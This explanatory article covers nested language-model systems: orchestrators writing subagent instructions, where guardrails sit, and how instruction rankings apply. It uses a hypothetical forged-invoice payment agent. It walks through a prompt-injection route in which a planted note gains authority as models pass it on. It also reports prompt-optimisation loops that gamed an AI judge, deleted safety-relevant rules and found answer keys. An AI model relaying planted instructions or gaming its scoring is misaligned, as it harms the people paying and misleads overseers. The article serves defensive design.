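# Nested language models: when an outer system writes an inner model's instructions, and whether guardrails survive

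## What a nested language model is and where guardrails sit

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply; ChatGPT and Claude both run on one. A nested language model is one that another program, often another language model, calls as a step in its own work. The calling program is the outer layer. It writes the inner model's input, collects the response and determines what happens next. The person who asked for the work may see none of this.

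Guardrails, the mechanisms meant to stop harmful or unauthorised behaviour, are harder to place in a nested system. In an ordinary chat, one model reads the standing rules and the person's request and writes the answer. A nested system divides this work among several models, or several runs of the same model, and the outer layer writes much of what each one reads.

### Calls, roles and system instructions

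A call is one request to a model and its response. The request goes to the provider, the company that serves the model, and the model keeps nothing from it afterwards. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise requires callers to send Claude the full history every time. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because a program resends the transcript with the new message at the end.

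OpenAI defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a single request can use, counting the input, the output and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Information outside the window does not affect the response.

Both companies can now store the transcript for the caller. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and lets a caller continue from an earlier one, while Anthropic has a test version of stored threads that expire five minutes after the last request. The caller has less text to resend, but the model still has no memory of its own, and OpenAI still charges for every earlier input token in the chain.

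Each message in a request carries a role, a label for where the message came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, has five roles:

- system, for messages that OpenAI itself adds
- developer, for messages from whoever built the application
- user, for the end user's input, and also a catch-all for other data
- assistant, for the model's own output
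- tool, for results from programs such as a web search

A message's role sets its authority level, which determines which instruction prevails in a conflict. The application, not the model, assigns the role. Anthropic uses "system" differently. In its *Mid-conversation system messages*, text in the system role counts as coming from the application's operator, which OpenAI calls the developer. "Deployer" covers both terms and means the person or company that builds the application and controls the outer layer. "System instructions", or the system prompt, are the standing instructions that the deployer's software sends above the user's message.

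System instructions are text that the caller writes and supplies with each call, not a setting inside the model. According to OpenAI's reference page *Cancel a response*, the contents of the "instructions" field do not carry over when a caller continues from a stored response, which OpenAI presents as a convenience for swapping them. A safety rule placed in that field on the first call is therefore absent from the second unless the deployer supplies it again. Developer messages saved inside a stored conversation do carry over, according to a post in the user forum thread *About System Message on Response API*, so how long a rule lasts can depend on how it is supplied. On Claude models that accept system messages partway through a conversation, Anthropic gives later ones precedence over earlier ones, so an outer layer can override its own rule in the middle of a task.

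The caller also controls the conversation history. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow a request to include assistant messages that the model never produced, and the inner model has no record of its own to compare them with. OpenAI also notes that, in applications built on its service, the assistant cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

### A second call and a second character

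People use "a model inside a model" to describe two arrangements that have little in common technically. In real nesting, the outer layer sends a new request and a model processes it in a separate context. In enacted nesting, someone asks one model to play another model within a single conversation.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a nested system in which a lead agent, or orchestrator, takes the user's question, plans the work and creates subagents that search in parallel. ("Agent" here means a language model that uses tools in a loop.) The lead agent divides the task and writes each subagent's objective, output format, limits and guidance on tools. Each subagent works in its own context window and returns its findings. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a lead Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus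 4 by 90.2%, though systems of this kind used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

Deployers can use a provider's orchestration instead of writing their own. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a beta feature for the GPT-5.6 models that lets a root agent create subagents on OpenAI's servers, and those subagents can create more. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents in a run, but by default only three can be active at once.

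In enacted nesting, one model plays the inner system within a single request and context window. For example, a user might describe an imaginary AI system, make up a system prompt for it and ask the model to answer as that system would. The made-up prompt gains no authority from its wording, because the application has labelled the message that contains it as the user's. Under the *Model Spec*, plain instructions in a user message have user authority, while quoted text and the assistant's own earlier output have none. Instructions from a fictional administrator therefore have no more authority than the user's own, and usually less.

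That is how OpenAI intends its models to behave, though the company concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Role-play may still lead a model to do things it would otherwise refuse, but the failure is then confined to one model on one call, and any filters covering that call still receive the whole exchange.

Enacted nesting becomes real when a program sends the text the model wrote for its character as a new request. The program can put that text in the system field, where it carries the deployer's authority. Counting the requests is a simple way to tell enacted nesting from real nesting.

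### An accounts assistant

In a hypothetical example, an employee at a small firm forwards a supplier's invoice to an accounts assistant and asks it to pay. The orchestrator sends one subagent to read the invoice and report the payee, the amount and the bank details. The orchestrator then writes instructions for another subagent, which makes the transfer in a browser already logged in to the firm's bank.

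Suppose the invoice is a forgery in which only the account number is wrong. The reading subagent has the forged document but cannot make payments. The transfer subagent can move the money, but it has only a name, a sum and an account number, which look like the details of any other payment. The employee's request is held elsewhere, as is the supplier's payment history if the firm has connected its records. The evidence of fraud and the ability to act on it may therefore never appear in the same call.

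### Four places for a guardrail

A guardrail for this assistant could sit in the model's training, in instructions that outrank the orchestrator's, in the provider's filters or in the application's own checks. How much control the outer layer has over the guardrail depends on where it sits. The table gives the provider's and the deployer's instructions separate rows because they behave so differently.

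| Place | Can the outer layer change it? | Can it remove it? | Can it fail to invoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Not through a call | Only by calling a different model | No, but it can leave out the facts that would trigger a refusal |
| Provider's instructions | No | Not on the provider's service | Only by calling a different model or service |
| Deployer's instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes, by omitting them from a call |
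| Provider's filters | Not by rewording instructions | Only by using another service | Depends on which calls the provider screens |
| Application's checks | Yes, where it controls the code | Yes, where it controls the code | Yes, by acting through a route that skips them |

A model keeps its training whether a person or another model writes its instructions. OpenAI trains its models towards the *Model Spec*, whose "root" rules no message can override. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, even when they arrive in the system role. An orchestrator cannot switch off this training by writing firmer instructions, but it may be able to choose a different model, since every request names one. A deployer who sends routine subtasks to a cheaper model therefore relies on that model's training. The larger weakness is that a model can only respond to the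 text in the call. Even a model that reliably refuses to assist fraud will not refuse if the only sign of fraud is in a document it never received.

Higher-ranked instructions are a firm barrier when they come from the provider. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes root and system rules as boundaries that neither users nor developers can override, and OpenAI may insert system messages that the developer does not know about. The ranking appears stable, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the present order to September 2025 and list no changes to it in the August 2026 revision.

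However, text that the deployer cannot remove is not always a guardrail. When a deployer turns on the hosted subagents, OpenAI gives every agent in the tree instructions that the deployer cannot edit or delete. These instructions explain how to create subagents and exchange messages, and contain no safety rules. OpenAI's *Agents* reference describes a separate managed service that also puts default base instructions before the deployer's own.

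The rule that would save the firm's money is a more specific instruction from the deployer, such as "never pay a new account number until someone has telephoned the supplier". It protects the transfer only if the outer layer includes it in the call to the transfer subagent, and in OpenAI's hosted version the root agent can choose how much of its context to pass down.

Provider filters are harder to assess from outside. Claude's interface can end a response as a refusal and, according to Anthropic, name the policy category that triggered it. OpenAI lists "content_filter" among the reasons for an incomplete response. An outsider can tell from these fields that a call can stop on policy grounds, but not whether a filter checked every call that went through or how much of a larger task it had access to. The outer layer controls what happens after a refusal and can stop, tell the user or try again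 with different wording.

The deployer builds the checks in the application, and a bank-details check would most naturally go there. Whether such a check runs depends on small design choices. In the feature for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets any agent in the tree request one of the deployer's own functions, but the application has to execute it. A check inside a "make payment" function would therefore cover every subagent that pays through that function. In OpenAI's managed service, subagents cannot use such functions at all, according to a second OpenAI guide also titled *Multi-agent*. They inherit the main agent's connections to outside tools, including the credentials, so the deployer would have to put the check in the payment tool itself. The accounts assistant's transfer subagent pays by clicking through a bank's website, so a check on the firm's payment function would never run.

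The phrase "the outer layer" can be ambiguous when the orchestrator is itself a model, because that model usually runs inside ordinary code that the deployer wrote. The deployer can delete a check in that code, but the orchestrating model cannot unless someone has given it access to the code. The model may still find a route that the check does not cover.

Some checks require a person to approve a payment before it is made. OpenAI announced one such check, ChatGPT Wallet, on November 13, 2026 in *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes. Before an agent pays, the user must review the merchant, items, total and card, then authorise the purchase with biometrics such as a face or fingerprint scan. The agent never holds the real card number. Reviewing the purchase details is probably enough to catch most shopping mistakes. An equivalent screen for the forged invoice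 would show a familiar supplier and the expected sum, and the employee would very likely approve the payment unless the screen also flagged that the account number was new.

### The question in testable form

Experiments can test which guardrails the outer layer controls and which receive enough information to judge. A tester could give the accounts assistant a forged invoice and record, for every call, which guardrails ran and what text each one received. The tester could then change only the outer layer, for example by dropping a rule from the transfer subagent's instructions or moving the payment from a function to the browser, and run the same invoice again. If a guardrail disappears or weakens between the runs, the outer layer controls it.

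If no guardrail ran on the transfer call, the assistant has a coverage failure. If one ran and passed the payment, the assistant has a detection failure, and the tester could check whether the guardrail had enough information by giving a competent accountant the same text. If the accountant spots the forgery, a better guardrail could catch it in the same position. If the accountant can't, the guardrail needs to see more of the surrounding task, and a more capable checking model reading the same few lines would be unlikely to help.

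## How an outer layer writes and rewrites the inner model's instructions

A programmer can drop a safety rule from the transfer subagent's instructions by deleting one line, but in many nested systems no programmer writes the inner model's instructions. An orchestrator may compose them during a task, another company's software may supply them, or a model may revise them repeatedly to raise a test score. These arrangements differ mainly in who can read the instructions before the inner model acts on them.

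| Arrangement | Who writes the instructions | Who can review them before the call | What the inner model sees | What returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subagents | A developer or model writes the standing part, the orchestrator writes each task | Anyone with the definition file, but usually nobody for the task | Its own system instructions, the task and usually the project's rules | A final report |
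| Subagents composed during the task | The orchestrator | Usually nobody | The task and whatever context the orchestrator selects | A summary, files and error messages |
| Third-party instructions | An outside server | The application and its user | The server's text, as edited by the application | The response, ideally after the user has reviewed it |
| Rewriting loops | An optimising model | Checks in code, a reviewing model and anyone who reads the saved prompt | The latest prompt and a test case | An answer, which the loop scores |

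### Fixed subagents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, lets Claude read and edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. The developer can define subagents for it in advance, each in its own file. A short header gives the subagent's name, a description of when to use it and, optionally, its tools and model. The rest of the file is its system instructions. Claude will write the file on request. Anthropic advises teams to store these files with the project's code, where colleagues can review and improve them.

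The definition file holds only the subagent's standing instructions. Claude writes the rest in a task message each time it delegates. It does so even when the developer picks the subagent by name, because the developer's message still goes to Claude, which decides what to pass on. In the main transcript, the developer sees the subagent's name and a few words about the task. If the accounts assistant worked this way, the firm could put its rule about telephoning suppliers in the definition file and check it once, but the payee and account number would arrive in a task message that probably nobody would read beforehand.

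Each subagent starts with an empty context window, into which Claude Code loads:

- the subagent's system instructions, with a few details such as the working directory
- Claude's task message
- the project's CLAUDE.md files, where developers keep standing rules
- a snapshot of the state of the code
- any reference material that the definition file lists

The subagent does not receive the conversation so far, the files Claude has read or Claude Code's own system instructions. The exception is a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation along with its instructions and tools.

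Two built-in subagents, for exploring code and planning, skip the CLAUDE.md files to save time and money, and developers can make their own subagents skip most of them too. Anthropic reasons that most rules don't need to reach the subagent because Claude still has them in the main conversation when it reads the subagent's report. This is sensible for a rule about which findings to ignore, but much weaker for a rule about actions, because a subagent can delete a file or send a payment before it reports back. Anthropic tells developers to restate any essential rule when they ask Claude to delegate, which still relies on Claude to pass it on. A firmer option for automated runs is a setting that adds the developer's text to the system instructions of every subagent except forks, including subagents created by other subagents.

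A misspelt field name in the header can also remove a restriction. Claude Code ignores any field name it doesn't recognise and reports no error, although recent versions record the problem in a debug log. A subagent inherits most of the main conversation's tools by default, so if the field listing forbidden tools is misspelt, the subagent keeps every tool it inherited. Even a correctly spelt restriction may not be enough. Anthropic's own example of a code reviewer has no editing tools but can still change files through the command line. Claude can also override the model named in the file when it starts a subagent.

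When the subagent finishes, Claude receives its final report, while the searches and commands behind it stay in a separate transcript that Claude Code keeps for 30 days by default. Before Claude sees the report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates its own system messages or mentions settings that bypass permission checks. It adds a backslash to the imitations so they don't work as system messages, and may add a warning line, but deletes nothing. Claude also receives a header stating that instructions or claims of approval inside the report have no authority from the user. These measures guard against orders in the report, but would not catch a false statement, in ordinary prose, that the subagent checked the supplier's bank details.

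Subagents can create their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation by default. In an interactive session, only the top subagent's summary comes back, so an event in the third layer reaches the main conversation only if three successive reports mention it.

### Subagents composed during the task

An orchestrator that designs its subagents as it goes leaves no definition file for anyone to review. In its research system, Anthropic at first let the lead agent write short instructions for its subagents, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question.

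To fix this, Anthropic required fuller instructions and added rules of thumb for how much effort to spend. The rules called for one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and perhaps more than ten for complex research. The company still found that small changes to the lead agent could alter its subagents' behaviour unpredictably. Reading the lead agent's prompt is therefore a poor substitute for reading the instructions the agent writes, which exist only once a task is under way.

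A more formal account of delegation comes from Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*. They describe any agent as a set of four parts, written Φ = (I, C, T, M):

- I, the instruction, which includes the goal and what counts as success
- C, the context, meaning the information selected for this task
- T, the tools the agent may use
- M, the model that does the work

The orchestrator can only delegate a task or finish with an answer. To delegate, it fills in all four parts, and the system builds a subagent to match. The subagent works only from the instruction and context it receives and can use only the tools on its list. It returns a short summary, any files or references it produced, and any error messages. In the experiments, another model reviewed the record of the subagent's work and summarised the main points.

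Each part of the subagent's setup affects a different guardrail. The outer system has to put the deployer's rules in the instruction and the evidence of fraud in the context. The tool list limits the damage a mistaken subagent can do, and the choice of model determines which safety training applies.

Ruan and colleagues tested how much context an orchestrator should pass to its subagents, using 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require searching, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They kept the subagent's model, tools and system instructions the same. The system solved 86% of the tasks when subagents received only an instruction, 84% when they inherited everything the orchestrator had, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what was relevant. The researchers attribute the failures without context to missing clues from earlier steps, and those with full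 context to distracting material. The best and worst results differ by only six tasks, so a larger sample might change the ranking. Still, the result gives deployers a practical reason to let the orchestrator trim what it passes on, though an orchestrator selecting what is relevant to "make this transfer" would reasonably leave out the invoice.

The quality of the orchestrator, which wrote the subagents' instructions, mattered more than the amount of context. With Gemini 3 Flash as the subagents' model, the system solved 80% of GAIA tasks when Gemini 3 Flash was also the orchestrator, but 57% when the orchestrator was Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Training the small model on about 2,000 examples of good delegation raised the figure to 68%. Ruan and colleagues measured task success and cost, but not whether refusals of harmful tasks also vary with the orchestrator.

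In AOrchestra, ordinary code still builds each subagent and carries the results back. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, takes away most of that fixed code. The model's output is itself a program, which the surrounding software runs, and that program writes the input for the next call. O'Connor defines the step as

self-call(prefix) := eval(complete(prefix))

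Here "complete" asks the model to continue a piece of text, and "eval" runs the text as a program. The model can decide which parts of its earlier work to keep. A safety rule in the first prompt would therefore last only as long as the model's programs kept copying it forward. The deployer still has one strong control, which is choosing the operations the programs can use, such as reading or writing files.

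Current models can run a task by calling themselves, though they seldom choose to. O'Connor asked GPT-5.4 to run simple games, such as an auction or twenty questions, by calling itself repeatedly, and it succeeded in 19 of 24 trials. On real programming tasks it tried to delegate only twice, and doing so probably hurt its work both times. In a harder version of the games, where the calls run independently of each other, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 22, which suggests that the skill is improving fast.

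### Instructions supplied by a third party

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The company offering a tool runs a server, and the application contains a client that communicates with it. The protocol's sampling feature lets the server use the application's model. For example, a company-register service used by the accounts assistant might need a model to judge whether two differently spelt names refer to the same supplier.

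The current specification page, the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, sets out the sequence:

1. The application calls one of the server's tools.
2. The server replies that it first needs a response from a model. It sends the messages for that model, along with any system instructions, tools and model preferences it wants to propose.
3. The client shows the request to the user, who can approve, edit or refuse it.
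4. The client sends the approved version to a model of its own choosing.
5. The client shows the response to the user and, after approval, returns it to the server.

The client may change or ignore the server's proposed system instructions without notifying the server. By default, the inner model receives only the server's material, without context from the application. A server can request more context, including from other connected servers, but the client may decline. The protocol's maintainers are also retiring this option.

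Of the four arrangements, this one is designed to have the most review, since both the application and a person can stop the call, but the safeguard depends on the application. The specification uses "should" for the human's ability to refuse and "must" for firm requirements such as the limit on response length, so an application that forwarded every request automatically would be ignoring only a recommendation. If it also copied the server's proposed instructions into the system field of a call to Claude, a third party's instructions would have the deployer's authority. Even a careful user might struggle to review every request, because the server can supply its own tools and keep the exchange going for many rounds, each with something new to approve.

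The maintainers deprecated sampling in the version of 28 July 2026. In the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), they promised that the feature would work for at least another twelve months and told developers not to build it into new software. According to the public proposal, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the feature was complex to implement, few applications had adopted it and it overlapped with alternatives. The new version also removes the general mechanism that let a server open a request to a client. According to the protocol's Python guide, a sampling request can now travel only inside a server's reply, as in the second step above.

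The Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* guide for TypeScript programmers recommends a simpler replacement, in which the server calls a model provider directly with its own account key. The server's owner then becomes the deployer of the inner call. The accounts assistant receives an ordinary tool result and may have no sign that a model produced it. The firm can still edit or refuse the use of the tool, but it can no longer do either to the inner call.

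How much protection this removes is debatable, because few applications supported sampling and a server could always have called a provider on its own account. The change also helps the firm, since the server can no longer put its text into calls that the firm's application makes. But a deployer who relied on the review step will need another way to learn what happens behind the tool.

### Rewriting loops

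In a rewriting loop, an outer model edits a prompt, and the system tests the new version and keeps the better one. Ruan and colleagues used this method to improve their orchestrator when it had several subagent models to choose from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 analyzed records of completed tasks and rewrote the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds. The best version raised accuracy on GAIA from 72% to 75% and cut the average cost per task from 70 to 57 cents. The same approach works on descriptions of how to use a tool. Anthropic built an agent that tried out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote the tool's description, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40% less time. Safety researchers use a related method in audits, where one model writes and revises another's prompt to see how the second model behaves.

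A loop needs a score, and for written work the score often comes from another language model acting as judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such loops on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. His system, called PROCTOR, divides the work among four models:

- The Orchestrator runs the tests and is the only one that can change the prompt.
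- The Critic looks at failed test cases and explains what went wrong, but may not propose wording.
- The Optimizer drafts a small edit.
- The Teacher grades the edit before the Orchestrator applies it.

The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher have no tools and start afresh in every round, though the Optimizer remembers earlier objections while it revises a rejected edit. The Orchestrator applies an edit only if it passes a set of checks in code and the Teacher approves it. It then runs the tests again and keeps the edit only if

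R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

where S is the current prompt, p is the edit, S ⊕ p is the edited prompt and R is the share of test cases passed.

Wahi arrived at this design after seeing simpler loops go wrong. In one prototype, the optimising model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The testing software could no longer read the judge's answers and silently recorded a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. Those scores happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop selected the prompt with the placeholder.

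Another failure bears more directly on guardrails. The test data mislabelled some contracts as compliant even though they lacked required tax clauses. When the inner model correctly flagged the missing clauses, the judge marked it wrong. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the inner model's prompt, though no one had asked it to. This improved the score but made the model worse at its job.

Loops also raised the judge's scores without improving the work. One loop filled the inner model's explanations with words the judge scored highly, and the model's reasoning score rose from 23% to 80%, but it got no better at finding defects. In early tests, models with access to files found saved answer keys and scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, compared with 68% using the same prompt without the files.

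The judge could be badly wrong even when nobody was gaming it. It gave 4 out of 5 to a piece of software that contained live passwords and discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Wahi rewrote the judge's scoring guide four times, but no version raised its agreement with the reference ratings. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the number of matches from 25 to 28 out of 54 collections of code. This is a small gain from a single run, and another model had produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

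PROCTOR therefore surrounds its model reviewers with fixed protections:

- The models under test run in a sealed environment with no saved answers to find.
- No model both proposes an edit and applies it.
- Checks in code reject an edit that is too large, breaks the required output format or tells the inner model to read files or run commands.
- On larger test sets, the Orchestrator holds back some cases that the editing models never see.
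- Each test set includes an impossible "canary" case, so a perfect score triggers an investigation for cheating.

If the code checks reject an edit, it stays rejected even if the Teacher approves it. Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 times that the fixed checks rejected or reversed a change. Six of these edits had passed both the code checks and the Teacher but then lowered the test score, in one case from 89% to 33%. Evidently, a model's review of an edit cannot predict how the edit will perform. Three others told the inner model to read files or run commands, which would have extended what it did as well as what it said.

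The count of 13 probably overstates how well the checks worked. Two rejections occurred because the Optimizer's written instructions allowed more examples than the code did. Another is the placeholder incident, but Wahi says elsewhere in the paper that the automatic gate let it through and only a human noticed.

Wahi measured accuracy on legal and programming tasks, not whether optimised prompts made the inner model more likely to help with harmful requests. His acceptance rule could allow that to happen, because it keeps any edit that leaves the pass rate unchanged, and deleting a safety rule that no test exercises wouldn't lower the pass rate. The code checks he describes look for unwanted additions and broken formats, not missing rules. The Teacher might give the deletion a low grade, but it grades edits on how well they generalise, their structure, their brevity and whether the model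 can follow them, and deleting a rule makes the prompt shorter.

For the accounts assistant, the rule about telephoning suppliers slows down every payment to a new account. If a loop scored the assistant on speed and correct payments using only genuine invoices, dropping the rule would improve the score. If the tests also included forged invoices, the rule could raise the score by preventing wrong payments. But this would add to the testing, which already uses by far the most tokens. In one 100-case run, the tests used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing, drafting and grading the edit took about 15,000. Essential rules can be protected with less computation by keeping them out of the text that the loop can edit and having ordinary code add them to every call.

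Even then, the inner model may not follow the rule. Four of Wahi's test cases kept timing out because a prompt told the model to open a reference file when it had no tools to do so. The Optimizer added a plain instruction further down not to try, which fixed two. The other two worked only after the Optimizer moved the new instruction above the original and stated that the new one took priority.

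## How an inner model decides whose instructions to follow

Wahi's Optimizer had to state in the prompt which of two conflicting instructions took priority, because both were in the same text and had equal rank. When instructions come from different sources, AI companies try to settle conflicts in advance by ranking the sources and training the model to follow the ranking. They designed these rankings for a conversation between one model, an application's developer and a user. In a nested system, the outer layer attaches the labels that set each message's rank, even for messages it wrote itself.

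### OpenAI's six authority levels

The newest Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent. The official list of changes mentions an update to the "chain of command", OpenAI's name for the ranking, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). However, thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". The six levels that OpenAI (2025) set out a year earlier therefore still describe it:

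| Level | Where its instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only the Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message | Root rules; OpenAI can also vary its own system rules by system message |
| Developer | The application's developer, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Root and system instructions |
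| User | The end user, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Any higher level; a developer or user can set aside the defaults, but only explicitly |
| Guideline | The Model Spec | Any developer or user instruction, even an implied one |
| None | Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, quoted or untrusted text, images and audio | Has no force unless a higher-level instruction grants it some |

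A request can override a guideline without mentioning it, as when a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Root rules have the highest authority, and if two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

OpenAI sets few root rules and gives developers wide latitude, on the theory that developers who restrict users too much will lose them to competitors. This depends on users noticing the restrictions, but an employee who forwards an invoice never sees the instructions a subagent receives. Competition is therefore unlikely to improve those instructions much.

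To find out which instructions apply, the model is supposed to work through a procedure:

1. Collect every instruction in the Model Spec, along with every instruction in plain, unquoted text in the system, developer and user messages.
2. Give each one the authority level of the section or message that contains it.
3. Ignore instructions found anywhere else, such as in a web page or a quoted email, unless a higher-level instruction has delegated authority to them.
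4. Discard any instruction that conflicts with the wording or the implied intent of a higher one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake.
5. Follow what remains. If some of it is impossible, admit that and do the rest, or decline if there is no way to proceed.

The model has to approximate these steps as it reads, since no separate program carries them out. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI's models still do not fully follow the new version of the document.

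Step 4 matters most for a nested system because it lets a later message cancel an earlier one of equal rank. In the new Model Spec's example, a user asks the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, then later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should check first and place the order if the user confirms the exception. Thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that. A deployer has more reason to object, because the later message in a nested system may come from an orchestrator. If the firm's rule about telephoning suppliers has the same rank as the orchestrator's message, the orchestrator can explicitly set the rule aside even though no person has changed their mind.

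### The ranking as a formula

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking more compactly. They work at OpenAI, and "IH" stands for instruction hierarchy, the research term for such a ranking. They treat every instruction as a limit on which responses are acceptable. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the i-th role, counting down from system through developer and user to tool. Then, for each role in turn:

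Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets have any response in common

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if they have none

The model narrows its options one level at a time and skips any level that would leave it with nothing to say.

Suppose a museum's chatbot can reply in English, French or German, with either one sentence or a full paragraph, which makes six kinds of reply. The system message specifies one sentence, which leaves three kinds. The developer message allows only English or French, which leaves two. If the user asks for French, the chatbot answers with one French sentence. If the user asks for German, neither remaining kind matches, so the chatbot ignores the request and answers with one sentence in English or French.

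The formula can reject too much when only part of a request conflicts with a higher-level instruction. If the user wants a full paragraph in French, no one-sentence reply can satisfy the whole request, so the formula, taken literally, would discard all of it, including the harmless part about French. OpenAI's procedure filters instructions one by one, so it would keep the French and drop the paragraph. This suits orchestrators better because they often write task messages with many parts, and a single forbidden line doesn't cancel the whole task. But the subagent also carries on with the rest of a message that contained something forbidden. For a payment, stopping to ask would usually be safer.

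### How text gains rank as models pass it on

Both versions of the ranking depend on each message having the right label. In an ordinary chat the labels are fairly reliable, because the developer's software puts the developer's words in one place and the user's in another. In a nested system, the software may fill a developer or user message with text written by another model, and that model may have drawn on anything it has read.

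The forged invoice in the accounts assistant had only a wrong account number. Suppose the next forgery also carries a short note, addressed to whoever handles the payment, that the new bank details need no telephone check. The note's authority changes as it moves through the system:

| Stage | Where the note appears | Authority under OpenAI's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The reading subagent opens the invoice | A tool result | None |
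| The orchestrator receives the subagent's report | A tool result | None |
| The orchestrator writes the transfer subagent's task | Plain text in a user or developer message | User or developer |

The reading subagent behaves correctly if it reports the note and doesn't act on it. The orchestrator may also just be passing on a relevant detail. But once the orchestrator writes "no telephone check needed" in its own words, the transfer subagent receives an ordinary instruction from a source it is trained to obey. The forger has then gained the authority of a user, or even of the firm, without getting any model to break the ranking.

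The deployer can limit this by choosing carefully which roles the orchestrator can write. If the firm's rule about telephoning suppliers is in the developer message and the orchestrator can write only user messages, the note can have at most user-level authority. The transfer subagent should then discard the note because it conflicts with the firm's rule. If the orchestrator also writes developer messages, the note can replace the rule. It also helps to keep outside text in quotation marks, or in the format OpenAI provides for untrusted text, because such text has no authority even inside a developer message. This works only if every summary keeps the quotation marks or format.

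A small change to the note, such as a claim that someone at the firm has already telephoned the supplier, defeats this arrangement. The rule forbids paying a new account until someone has made that call, so the note now appears to satisfy the rule instead of contradicting it. The transfer subagent can use a ranking of instructions to choose between two conflicting orders, but not to check whether a statement is true, and it has no telephone log to consult.

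Under step 3, a higher-level instruction can also delegate authority to a document. This is useful when a developer wants the model to follow a style guide or a user wants it to complete a form. But if an orchestrator tells its subagent to "follow the payment instructions on the invoice" and the invoice is forged, it gives the forger the same authority. Most reviewers would probably approve that instruction.

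The inner model has little chance of noticing who first wrote an instruction, because a message's role label doesn't record it. For example, a payment instruction that the firm's finance director typed and one that an orchestrator adapted from a forged invoice can reach the subagent that makes transfers as identical text with the same role label.

### Rules for models that delegate

The subagent can't trace where its instructions came from, so much depends on how the orchestrator delegates. Under the Model Spec, a model needs authorisation to create subagents, and every subagent below it must work within the same scope. Thezvi notes that the new version also bars the model from getting around a restriction through delegation or other indirect action. If an orchestrator may not pay a new account without a telephone call, it also may not ask a subagent to make the payment without one.

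A scope is an agreed limit on what the model may do. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Model Spec in which the model books a business trip to London. Before it starts, it must propose a clear scope, with a maximum budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour time limit. It may not exceed those limits even when doing so would serve the user's interests.

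An orchestrator can copy a ban on lying to any number of subagents without weakening it, but a scope that contains a number is harder to pass down. If the orchestrator gives the whole $4,000 limit to one subagent that books flights and another that books hotels, each can obey its instructions while together they spend $8,000. The orchestrator has to divide the budget or keep a running total, which is more reliable when ordinary software does it than when a model is instructed to.

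Vague instructions don't expand what a model is allowed to do. In another example from Clubic, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. An orchestrator under pressure to finish might well give a subagent a similarly open-ended order, and the subagent should interpret it just as narrowly.

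One example closely resembles the accounts assistant. The user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop in a case involving the supplier's bank details. This is sensible behaviour for a single model that has both the invoice and the authorisation, but the example gives less guidance to the transfer subagent, which never sees the invoice. Thezvi says many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases, and nesting easily makes this obvious case difficult.

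The revision also moves OpenAI's principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, with clearer guidance on authorisation, according to Infobae. This lets a person in an ordinary chat accept the side effects of their own request, but in a nested system the orchestrator may write the user message, so it could waive the principle on the person's behalf. It is unclear whether this matters in practice. Thezvi regrets the change but relays an assessment generated by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it has no practical effect, given what users could already do.

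Another protection that stays at root level requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. This applies even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. If an orchestrator merely describes a payment as a test, the transfer subagent must still treat the payment as real.

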